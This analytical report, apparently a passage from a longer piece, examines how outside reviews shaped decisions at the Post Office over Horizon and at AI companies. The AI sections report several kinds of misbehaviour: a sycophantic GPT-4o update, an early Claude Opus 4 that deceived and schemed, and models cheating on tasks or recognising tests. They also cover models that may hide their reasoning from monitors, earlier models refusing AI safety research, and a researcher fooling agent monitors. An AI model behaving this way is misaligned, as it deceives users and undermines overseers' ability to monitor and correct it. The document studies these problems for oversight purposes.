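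Counsel also pointed out that MacLeod and Williams had been involved in the events under review. Parker replied that he had not thought at the time that this might taint their advice, and that MacLeod had joined the company only that year.

The new review also affected whether the minister could hear from the earlier reviewers. On 9 October 2015 Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive, told Parker she would recommend that the minister not meet Second Sight until his inquiry was over. She would recommend the same for Anthony Hooper, the retired judge who had chaired the mediation scheme's working group. Vennells wrote that a meeting would undermine the case for an independent investigation and that Second Sight would probably make it public. She also feared that sub-postmasters who expected the government to step in would abandon mediation. The minister would have gone without a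 direct account from the people who knew most about the complaints because someone else was about to review them.

### What Swift concluded

Swift reported on 8 February 2016. He had read Deloitte's documents, interviewed Second Sight, Deloitte and Fujitsu, and had some training on a Horizon terminal. Most of his information came through the company's legal department, but he wrote that it had withheld nothing he asked for, so in that respect he had better access than Second Sight.

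Much of what he wrote was reassuring. He knew of several bugs but saw nothing to suggest they had caused wider losses, and he accepted the company's claim that Horizon worked accurately for the vast majority of users the vast majority of the time.

Horizon's accuracy across all branches is a poor guide to its accuracy in the cases that led to an accusation. Suppose, using invented rates, that in one year it wrongly shows a large shortfall in 0.2 per cent of the 11,500 branches, or 23 of them, while theft by sub-postmasters causes a large shortfall in another 40. Horizon is then free of serious error in 99.8 per cent of branches, but 23 of the 63 large shortfalls, or 37 per cent, are false. A company that prosecutes people over shortfalls needs to know what share of those shortfalls are false.

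Swift also read a sample of the mediation files. He left out the 37 applicants with convictions, because mediation could not overturn a conviction, and chose 11 of the other 113. Second Sight had not been willing to conclude in any of the 11 that Horizon caused the loss. But a sample this small can easily miss a problem. If bugs had caused the losses in 11 of the 113 cases, a random sample of 11 would miss them all about three times in ten.

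Swift noticed a more serious weakness in the files. The Post Office's investigators knew Horizon well but were not computing experts, and nobody had asked Fujitsu to examine the applicants' records for bugs. He thought someone could search the transaction logs of many branches at once for unusual patterns. Deloitte told him two people would need about four weeks to set up such a search, plus an unknown time to run it. Given what the Post Office had already spent, Swift recommended only that it consider the search.

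He was firmer about remote access. He thought it unlikely that Fujitsu's staff had abused their powers and expected further inquiries to be "wild goose chases". But the Post Office had consistently given the impression that these powers did not exist, so he thought it was obliged to find out how Fujitsu had used them. He recommended full reviews of balancing transactions and of access to the audit store over Horizon's whole lifetime. He also wanted specialist lawyers to advise whether the Post Office should give Deloitte's findings to the people it had prosecuted and to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice.

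Swift also recommended that lawyers check whether convictions for false accounting were safe where the Post Office had dropped theft charges in return for guilty pleas, if there had never been enough evidence of theft. He wanted forensic accountants to find out whether unclaimed money in the Post Office's own suspense account belonged to branches.

Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, might have changed Swift's view of how likely abuse was. Roll had told the BBC that staff sometimes altered financial records remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Second Sight had a recorded interview with him. Warmington and Henderson said that in it he described secretly correcting errors so that the Post Office would not fine Fujitsu for them. Swift had only their summary, and Fujitsu did not recognise the story. He decided that it was too vague and second-hand to support criticism of either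 company. That was a fair judgement of the evidence he had, but he did not meet Roll.

### Four copies

The BBC reports that only four copies of Swift's review existed and that neither the Post Office's board nor the government received one. Parker denied to the inquiry that he had deliberately hidden it. He said he had followed the advice of the company's lawyers and called the matter one of his regrets. Post Office Scandal's *Secret 2016 Post Office Chairman's Report Not Shared With PO Board* reports that MacLeod gave the advice and that the full board did not see the follow-up work either. In 2020 another director, Ken McCall, raised what the website calls Parker's "significant error of judgement", and the government's representative on the board reported it to the government.

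Ministers knew earlier that the review had made recommendations, because Parker had promised Neville-Rolfe that he would carry them out unless someone gave him a persuasive reason not to. But a chairman's summary is a poor substitute for a review that contains both general reassurance and a specific contradiction of what the company had told Parliament. *The Swift Review* (2022), a working paper by legal academics, argues that the account of the review given to Parliament was at least arguably misleading, because it suggested that there was no systematic problem. It also says the advice to keep the review from the board was probably wrong, or else the product of a conflict of interest.

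The academics go further in Legal Futures' *Independent barristers' review "contributed to Post Office cover-up"*, saying that others used the review in a cover-up and that in some ways the review contributed to one. The claim that others used it is easier to support. Swift was too reassuring about the software, but he told the chairman plainly that the company's public statements were wrong and advised him on what to do about it.

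It is hard to know what the directors would have done with a copy of the review. Some might have stopped worrying when they reached the phrase "wild goose chases". But all of them would have known that there were eight recommendations, and any of them could have asked a few months later what had happened to each.

### Moving the work under legal privilege

By June 2016 a large group of sub-postmasters was taking the Post Office to court, and the company's lawyers were worried about the work Swift had recommended. In England, litigation privilege, a form of legal privilege, lets a party to a lawsuit withhold material prepared for the lawsuit from its opponents. It may not cover an inquiry that a chairman orders to find out whether his company has wronged people.

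The Post Office Project's *Putting privilege at the centre of things* (2024) describes what happened next using the evidence of Anthony de Garr Robinson, the barrister who advised the company on the case. Andrew Parsons, the solicitor in charge of the defence, asked him for reasons Parker should not complete the recommendations, and offered several of his own. Parsons said that the work overlapped with the lawsuit, which would deal with the same questions more thoroughly and on another timetable, and that it might not be privileged. He added that if the company sent the results to the minister, it might lose any privilege it had, and the public might obtain them under freedom of information law. Parsons admitted that the request felt somewhat unpleasant, since the lawyers were being asked for "political cover" for the chairman, but he thought that ending Parker's review was right anyway.

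Robinson called the privilege argument "overriding". He also thought the work would be very helpful to the lawsuit, and he told the inquiry he had no interest in the politics. He had considered the matter only as a civil litigator, and it was for criminal lawyers to say whether possible miscarriages of justice required more. He accepted that he had not considered the iniquity exception, under which lawyers' communications lose their protection if they further serious wrongdoing.

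According to a letter written after a meeting on 9 June, Robinson advised the company to pursue only four of Swift's eight recommendations, adapted to the lawsuit and only so far as they would advance its case. The company's legal team alone would oversee the work, to reduce the risk that the sub-postmasters would see the results. Robinson told the inquiry that he could not reconcile parts of this letter with his e-mails of the day before. He suggested that the letter might be incomplete, or that the company had already carried out the other four recommendations.

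This was nominally an uptake of 50 per cent, but even the four surviving recommendations now had a different purpose. Swift had wanted someone to establish how often Fujitsu had altered branch accounts, whatever the answer. Under the letter's terms, the lawyers would pursue that question only as far as the answer might help the Post Office win.

The case for privilege is reasonable. People may stop asking for candid assessments if they fear an opponent will read them, and a company being sued has to be able to investigate its own weak points. The Post Office Project accepts this but objects to bringing under privilege an existing inquiry that had another purpose. The objection seems right, because Parker had commissioned the review at a minister's request to find out whether people had suffered injustice, and the lawsuit didn't make that question less urgent.

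Privilege is also a weak reason for keeping a review from the company's own directors. Privilege limits what opponents in a lawsuit can demand, and the board is on the same side as the lawyers. Sharing a review with the government is riskier but possible. UKGI, the state-owned company that looks after the government's shareholdings, later received advice from the Post Office's barristers under a protocol that expressly preserved privilege and confidentiality.

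### What the government could see as owner

The government wholly owned the Post Office but left its management to the board. From 2012 one director represented the state, and until 2014 this was Susannah Storey. The government kept her separate from the officials who oversaw the company because they were negotiating its funding and the Post Office did not want one of them in the boardroom. She met the head of these officials regularly, but they did not receive her board papers. An internal review by UK Government Investments (UKGI) found that the officials had relied largely on information and assurances from the company.

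The arrangement changed in March 2014, two months before Deloitte's first report, when Richard Callard became both head of the oversight team and the government's director. He also joined a board subcommittee on "Sparrow", the company's name for the Horizon complaints. These roles gave the government a much better chance of hearing bad news. But a government director can read only what the company gives its directors, so when Parker kept Swift's review from the board, he also kept it from Callard.

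According to UKGI's review, officials knew about Horizon but didn't press harder because they considered the Post Office's other problems greater threats. In its early years as a separate company, the Post Office was losing a lot of money, had a large pensions deficit and was reorganising thousands of branches. This explanation is believable, but UKGI was reviewing its own performance and had an obvious interest in giving it. UKGI also marked the review confidential and privileged and restricted it to its own staff. The public can read it now because the inquiry published it.

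The inquiry has not yet said who should have shared what with whom. In July 2025 its chairman, Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his report, which covers the suffering of the victims and the payment of compensation. The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame* quotes his view that the company's leaders "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" when they should have realised the system had faults. A year later, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) wrote that he was still some months from finishing the other five volumes, which he will publish together. He had sent warning letters to the people and organisations he criticises in the second and third volumes, and they may reply before he finalises the text.

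Criminal charges are further off. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that police are concentrating on 15 suspects and hope to have their files ready by late 2027 or early 2028. With so much still undecided, the e-mails and letters of 2015 and 2016 are better evidence than anyone's current memory of them.

### Rival advice that people could read

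A rival review can be wrong despite wide access and attentive readers. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let a group of outsiders read the agency's secret evidence on Soviet nuclear forces and write their own estimate. The group became known as Team B. Its best-known panel, led by the historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the CIA had badly underestimated Soviet ambitions, and newspapers reported the gist before the end of the year. That year's official estimate was also gloomier than earlier ones, though the CIA's analysts may already have been becoming more pessimistic.

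Several of Team B's claims held up poorly. It expected the Soviet Union to build far more Backfire bombers than were actually built. When it found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that the Soviets might have hidden one. The organisers had deliberately chosen people who were pessimistic about Soviet intentions, so the exercise tested the CIA's optimism without also testing that pessimism.

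Other rivals had no special access and relied on publicity. In May 2020 David King, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, set up Independent SAGE to advise on the pandemic alongside SAGE, the government's own scientific group. Its members broadcast their discussions and published their reports. Ministers did not have to respond to them, and some members also advised the government through SAGE's subgroups, so the effect of the public advice is very hard to isolate.

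American doctors' organisations could influence decisions more directly. After Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed every member of the federal vaccine committee in June 2025, the American Academy of Pediatrics published a childhood vaccination schedule that departed from federal advice on COVID-19. Several states based some of their own rules on medical societies' recommendations. Other officials had the power to adopt the academy's advice, so it did not have to persuade Kennedy.

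### Who controls the copies

Nobody outside the Post Office could adopt Swift's recommendations in this way, because they didn't know what the recommendations were. The company's lawyers drafted the question he was asked, supplied most of his documents, advised on who could read his review and took charge of the work that followed. Each step has an ordinary justification, and large organisations often route sensitive reviews through their legal departments. But when the same few people carry out all four steps, they can limit a review's influence without disputing any of its findings.

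A chairman could prevent much of this by naming who will read the report before the reviewer starts. If Parker had agreed with Neville-Rolfe in October 2015 that the whole board and her department would each receive the full text, anyone who later wanted to withhold it would have had to ask for a change and explain why. He could also have asked for the facts about Horizon in one document and the advice on legal liability in another. The lawyers could then have argued for keeping the advice secret without also withholding the facts.

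This would not have guaranteed a different result. The Post Office rejected the opinion on remote access that Second Sight gave it in 2015. But the sub-postmasters could have used Deloitte's findings whatever the board thought of them. Swift suspected that defence lawyers would have considered Fujitsu's powers relevant to their clients' cases. A defendant who knew of the balancing tool could have asked whether anyone had used it on her branch, and the Post Office would have had to find out.

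## What AI companies' release records show

Almost nobody outside the Post Office knew what Swift had told its chairman. AI companies publish far more about the advice they receive, although they choose what to include.

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card or model card, a document that describes the model and the tests that staff and outsiders ran on it. Companies publish some cards late or not at all, and Fortune (2025) reported that Google and OpenAI had both been criticised for this. Anthropic also writes risk reports, in which it gives its reasoning about how much danger its models pose. A company may publish a post-mortem after a mistake, and some outside reviewers publish their own papers.

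Readers who go through these documents together can often trace a reviewer's criticism to a changed test or a rewritten paragraph, but tracing one to a changed release decision is much harder.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, despite doubts among its own testers. It finished the rollout on 25 April and later published an account of what had happened. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

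OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks made before the update was launched. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Experts on OpenAI's staff also spent time talking to the model, which the company informally called "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly named sycophancy, partly because some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy.

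OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions alone justified holding back an update with good results, and it chose to launch. By Sunday 27 April its staff could see that something was wrong, and on Monday they began to restore the earlier version. The company later described the launch as "the wrong call".

By OpenAI's account, the decision-makers heard the warning in time, considered it and went ahead anyway, so the testers had no influence on the launch. But OpenAI wrote the account after the failure was public, and didn't include the number of testers who objected or their exact words.

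"Slightly off" gives a decision-maker little to work with. The comment would be more useful if OpenAI knew how often its testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. If the testers had been uneasy about every one, their unease in April would not have helped OpenAI distinguish a bad update from a good one.

The favourable evidence was also weaker than it looked, because OpenAI's user trials rely on the same kind of measure it had used in training. It had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. People who enjoy being agreed with will favour an agreeable model in both training and trials, so the trial results did little to confirm that the training had improved the model. The testers were the only people in the process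 likely to notice a fault that users enjoyed.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It had used tests for deception and hallucination (confident false statements) mostly to track its overall progress. It now promised to treat these faults, and problems with personality and reliability, as possible reasons to block a launch. It also promised to block launches on testers' judgement even when user trials looked good, and it began adding sycophancy tests to the release process. The testers' warning probably shaped these rules, but only because the launch went wrong. The best evidence that the rules work would be a later launch that OpenAI blocked because its testers were uneasy, even though users liked the model.

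### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The model's system card was Anthropic's first to include a detailed assessment of misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers don't want (Anthropic, 2025). For this assessment, Anthropic had hired Apollo Research to test an early version of the model.

*Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes Apollo's advice against deploying the early version "either internally or externally". Apollo gave this advice because the model deceived and schemed, meaning it secretly pursued its own aims, so often in situations where deception would help it. Apollo advised against deployment even though it thought the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming.

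Anthropic replied in the card that its own staff had seen much the same thing. It attributed the results "largely but not entirely" to the early version being far too willing to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before users talk to it. Anthropic had not yet dealt with this fault when Apollo ran its tests, but the reply implies that it reduced the fault before launch.

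A tally of how often companies follow advice would misrepresent this case. Anthropic did not release the version that Apollo rejected, but nothing suggests that it had ever planned to, so this is weak evidence that it followed the advice. Releasing Claude Opus 4 did not clearly go against Apollo's advice either, because Apollo had not advised on the finished model.

Apollo's influence depends on whether its advice led Anthropic to fix the fault sooner or more thoroughly. Anthropic says it already knew most of what Apollo told it. If so, it would probably have fixed the fault anyway, though a blunt outside opinion may have made the work more urgent. Anthropic had an obvious reason to say it had already found the problem, but the claim may well be true.

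The words "not entirely" are also unexplained. Apollo could have tested the final model for whatever remained, but a commenter quoted in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* writes that Anthropic did not hire it again to do so. METR's later description of Apollo's work fits this, since it mentions only observations from an early checkpoint. The public therefore has to rely on Anthropic's own statements and tests for the claim that the released model was much better.

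Once the developer had repaired the obvious fault, a second round would also have let testers look for subtler ones. If a model obeys almost any bad instruction, testers can't easily tell which of its deceptions come from obedience and which come from something else.

The same commenter thought companies that neither admit such risks nor take reasonable precautions were far worse. Outsiders can criticise how Anthropic responded to the advice only because Anthropic published it, even though it was embarrassing.

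### Counting the gpt-oss recommendations

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 gives the best measure of uptake of outside advice at an AI company. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) lists METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang as the outside reviewers of OpenAI's retraining experiments. They received an early draft of OpenAI's paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers.

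OpenAI decided what the reviewers could recommend. According to METR, a recommendation had to concern better ways of measuring dangerous abilities, bear on catastrophic risk, and be something OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. Adopting every recommendation would not have meant that METR supported the release.

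The review was better timed than many. The first results METR saw came from an older model, o4-mini. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss after hearing the reviewers' suggestions, so the suggestions could affect the main experiment as well as its description.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI and METR count what happened to them differently.

| What is counted | Adopted | Recommended | Uptake |
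|---|---|---|---|
| All of METR's, by METR's tally | 8 | 17 | 47% |
| METR's urgent ones, by METR's tally | 5, and 1 in part | 6 | 83% |
| All of METR's, as METR reads OpenAI's model card | 9 | 17 | 53% |
| All three reviewers', by OpenAI's tally | 11 | 22 | 50% |
| All three reviewers' urgent ones, by OpenAI's tally | 9 | 12 | 75% |

METR's figures of eight and nine may differ because of the recommendation it counts as partly adopted. OpenAI's totals are harder to reconcile with METR's. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made five, and at most 11 of the 22 could be urgent, but OpenAI counts 12. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations, or treated one as urgent if any reviewer had marked it so. A reader can truthfully report an uptake of 47 to 83 per cent, depending on the count used.

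Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. METR thought this test especially important. It was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's earlier model o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. The table gives four of METR's six urgent recommendations.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's response | METR's verdict |
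|---|---|---|
| Check that the ProtocolQA results are sound | Corrected a version that had overstated performance, reran the models and added a similar new test | Implemented |
| Show how biology and cybersecurity results change with more computing | Reported adding charts for both areas, though METR found them for only one test | Implemented |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported the two kinds of failure separately | Implemented |
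| State what would count as a High level of capability, and why | Explained why it kept ProtocolQA, but published no clear criteria | Partly addressed |

In the model card, OpenAI also explains why it rejected three urgent recommendations. It does not say who proposed them, but they probably came from the other reviewers, because METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of METR's. One was to let the model make many attempts at every test and keep the best. OpenAI had done this for some tests and expected little benefit from doing it for the rest. Another was to compare the model with OpenAI's closed models, counting the closed models' refusals as failures. OpenAI answered that it would learn little from this because those models hardly ever refused the harmless stand-in tasks it used for testing.

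The remaining suggestion was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test gave a safety signal the others did not, and that wider changes to its criteria were outside the scope of this release. It could hardly satisfy both the reviewer who wanted to drop the test and METR, which wanted to make it more reliable. In an uptake rate, whichever suggestion OpenAI declined would count as a failure to listen to a reviewer.

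### Whether any result would have stopped gpt-oss

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "High" level for dangerous capabilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach that level, even in a version OpenAI had retrained to be dangerous. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August.

OpenAI's biology results were mixed, and whether a model looks dangerous depends on which tests and baselines OpenAI chooses. Every model scored below the experts' median of 42 per cent on ProtocolQA and below the expert baseline on the new test OpenAI added. But every model beat the average human score of 40 per cent on a virology test. On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, all of them beat the 80th percentile of experts, but none reached the experts' consensus score.

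METR's request for clear criteria was therefore its most important recommendation. OpenAI told METR that it decides through "a holistic process" that also considers threats and safeguards. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

If gpt-oss had scored slightly above the expert baseline on the new test, a published rule equating that score with High capability would have forced OpenAI to treat the model as High or openly break the rule. Under a holistic process, the advisory group could have pointed to other tests with more reassuring results. The reviewers clearly changed the experiments, but they could have changed the decision only if some possible result would have stopped the release, and OpenAI did not let outsiders check whether one existed. Using judgement is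 reasonable because no single score captures how dangerous a model is, but outsiders then have to trust the people who exercise it.

SecureBio also tested the model directly. OpenAI wanted to know whether releasing gpt-oss would make freely available models much more capable in dangerous areas of biology. SecureBio found that the retrained version generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the most capable open model available for comparison. The comparison was uneven because nobody had retrained the DeepSeek model, and the way the DeepSeek model searched the web added some uncertainty.

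That result might have counted against release. But other companies then released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI found in its own follow-up tests that these models came close enough for gpt-oss to add little. This argument is reasonable, because a new model adds less danger when people can already download one as good. However, the outside finding mattered much less because of these competitors' releases, and the model card doesn't show what OpenAI would have decided if they had come a month later.

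Comparing the early draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version would best show what the reviewers changed. METR's account of the request for criteria originally referred to the differences between the two. METR removed the reference after OpenAI, which treats unpublished drafts as confidential, asked it to. METR writes that its conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost a direct comparison on the most important recommendation.

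### Anthropic's first sabotage report

Anthropic has let METR publish such before-and-after comparisons for its risk reports. Two of the three reports METR reviewed are about sabotage, which Anthropic defines as actions an AI takes on its own, against its developers' wishes, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

| METR's review | Subject | Model already public? | METR's view of the conclusion | Issues METR withdrew |
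|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Yes, for months | Agreed | Total fell from 23 to 12 |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes, for weeks | Agreed | 2 significant, 6 minor |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes, for months | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate | 1 significant, 1 minor, in expectation of changes |

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from the company's alignment tests and some of its internal evidence on the models' ability to work alone. They also gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm and asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had completed only one interview by the time they published. They could not directly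 verify some of what Anthropic told them, including its estimates of how much more computing power had gone into training the newer model.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. Its main disagreement was about whether Claude Opus 4 could hide bad intentions. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can check it for signs of trouble. If a developer penalises suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to leave it out while still behaving badly.

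Anthropic at first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised sections of its report.

Few other records of AI reviews come this close to proving influence. METR's question led directly to Anthropic correcting its original, mistaken answer, and without METR the mistake would probably have stayed in the report. But Anthropic had already released the models the report covered, so METR changed the company's account of the risk, not its decision to release them. The exchange may affect later models. METR recommended avoiding unnecessary pressure on models' reasoning and found it promising that Anthropic had suggested steps in that direction.

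METR also asked for better records of incidents, tests of whether a model can tell it is being tested, and measurements of how well Anthropic's monitors catch bad behaviour. An early version of its review contained 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version contained nine minor and three significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were no longer there.

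### Two reviews of the same report

Anthropic gave METR its unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026. METR sent back a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March. METR then published a review of each version and recommends the first review because it covers the report as originally received (METR, 2026).

Comparing the two shows which objections the reviewers dropped. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers objected that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning, one stage of training, as the main way a model might acquire dangerous goals, although other stages could also produce them. After the revision, they dropped this objection, and their verdict on Anthropic's claim that such goals were unlikely moved from "mostly agree" to "agree". They also dropped a request for a clearer account of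 the abilities that sabotage requires.

A pair of reviews like this is better evidence than a company's statement that it took advice into account, because the same people judged both texts by the same standard. But when an objection disappears from the second review, the company's case for the model is stronger only if the company found new evidence. It may instead have deleted or softened the sentence the reviewers objected to.

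Two major objections remained after the revision. First, METR thought that Claude Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's alignment tests as tests and behave better in them. METR had also caught the model cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. Second, Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR thought would not reliably catch worrying new abilities. METR recommended stricter tests and wanted Anthropic to monitor nearly all internal use of its coding tool instead of about 10 per cent.

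Anthropic answered more than two dozen queries by private message. METR marked the issues it dropped or downgraded as a result, so readers can see that it was satisfied but can't see its reasons.

More information sometimes raised reviewers' concerns. Anthropic had reported that the model was significantly better than its predecessors at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed. It then told METR privately that the experiment behind this result had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried about undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

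### The survey of 16 employees

METR examined the survey more closely when it reviewed another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, which covered whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, and reported that none believed the model met the threshold.

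At first, three had thought it likely and two had thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been judging a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model. METR noted that employees might feel pressure to change their answers in a direct conversation, though it found no reason in the summaries it read to think the pressure had been strong. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no.

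The answer options were also a problem because the lowest was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 30 per cent, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported a unanimous result. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent, or letting people write in any figure.

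METR again published two versions of its review. The second dropped two issues because METR expected Anthropic to make changes, including correcting the count of survey answers. METR based this version on those expected changes, whereas in March it had read the revised report.

### What METR would have concluded at launch

METR (2026) wrote in a summary of its original review that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. In the March review of sabotage, METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

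This reasoning about the model is sound. Months of public use are much stronger evidence than a single safe shuttle landing, because many people had the chance to discover what the model could do. But Anthropic's executives did not have this evidence on the day of the release, so METR's final verdict does not show that outside reviewers would have backed the decision at the time.

METR writes that without the newer evidence it would have requested much more information, and would have rated some issues as critical if it had found the answers unsatisfactory. After an earlier review, Anthropic might have produced better evidence and still released the model on the same date, delayed the release, or released the model despite METR's objections.

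Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews. It vetoed neither, but the possibility of a veto is a reason for caution about judging the practice from published reviews alone.

### Other reviews in 2026

Tests done before a release can affect it. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists METR's pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting as an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR concluded that current models would still find this very hard, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Anthropic can use such a result to fix its monitors, whatever it decides about the next release.

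Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not. Zvi also complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his own objections at several points without changing its conclusions. He is not a neutral judge of his own objections, but a company can include a critic's point in a report without changing its decision.

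These documents also mention government tests, usually with little detail. For example, in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that earlier models had sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, especially in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, and that the new model was much better. METR asked what had caused the improvement and withdrew its objection after Anthropic explained privately. The public therefore cannot tell whether the institute's tests contributed to the improvement.

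## Boards, safety committees and expert councils inside AI companies

AI companies describe a model's tests in its system card, but they seldom publish what their own committees advised about releasing it. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's committees comes from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, held in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, where witnesses testified under oath. The rest comes mostly from journalists and campaigners, and some of it is public only as one outlet's summary of another's report.

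### OpenAI's chain of review

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal review body called the Safety Advisory Group assesses how a model could cause severe harm, whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points to two weaknesses in this arrangement. First, OpenAI left the advisory group's duties out of the Frontier Governance Framework, a narrower document it published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules. California can penalise the company for violating that framework, but presumably not for bypassing the advisory group. Second, OpenAI declared that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for hacking before updating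 the Preparedness Framework to specify what safeguards such a model needs. The advisory group would then have had to judge the safeguards without a written standard. OpenAI had said in August that it would update the framework.

The Safety and Security Committee is above OpenAI's leadership and belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose. In return, OpenAI agreed that the committee could require safeguards, including halting a release. The company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they make decisions about safety and security.

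The committee can stop the launch even if an executive rejects the advisory group's recommendation, provided somebody tells it about the disagreement.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the committee. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), he said its four members look at all kinds of safety problems, not only catastrophic ones. A chatbot that harms people's mental health would count. Altman had left the committee by mid-September 2024, according to thevergetoday, a site that copies articles from The Verge. His departure at least meant the chief executive no longer helped review his own decisions.

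### Two formal delays

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model. On many other occasions, he said, models were delayed because the committee asked questions or wanted more data before its final review. He also said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial for The Verge, also reported his testimony about formal delays.

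Kolter's sworn testimony is probably the best public evidence that an internal body at an AI company affects release dates. A formal request also presumably leaves records that could contradict him. But he was describing his own committee's work, and the public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what changed in the meantime. A week's delay for a missing test result is very different from a two-month delay because the committee thought a model was dangerous.

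The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's leaders respect the committee, or that the committee asks only for delays the leaders will accept.

The number of formal requests is also hard to interpret. Suppose a company plans 40 launches, and its committee would object to the original plans for ten of them. The developers foresee eight of the objections and fix those models before the committee meets, so it formally delays only two launches, and an observer sees it intervene in 5 per cent of them. The committee actually changed 25 per cent of launches if the developers made the fixes only because they feared a veto, but 5 per cent if they would have made them anyway.

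### Who works for the committee

Not For Private Gain welcomed Kolter's testimony but complained that nobody had explained the delays. It also noted that the committee's members are part-time directors, and found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the foundation had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. The hires it has announced work on grants and general operations. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company, called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

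OpenAI may have assigned staff to the committee without announcing it. The company has about 200 people working on safety, according to Lopatto and Field, and the committee hardly needs to duplicate them. But if it relies on them, most of what it knows comes from people whose work it is supposed to oversee. The company must also provide the foundation with free staff and resources, under an agreement that neither has published. NASA's safety offices similarly got their money from the programmes they monitored, but had nothing like the committee's power to halt a launch.

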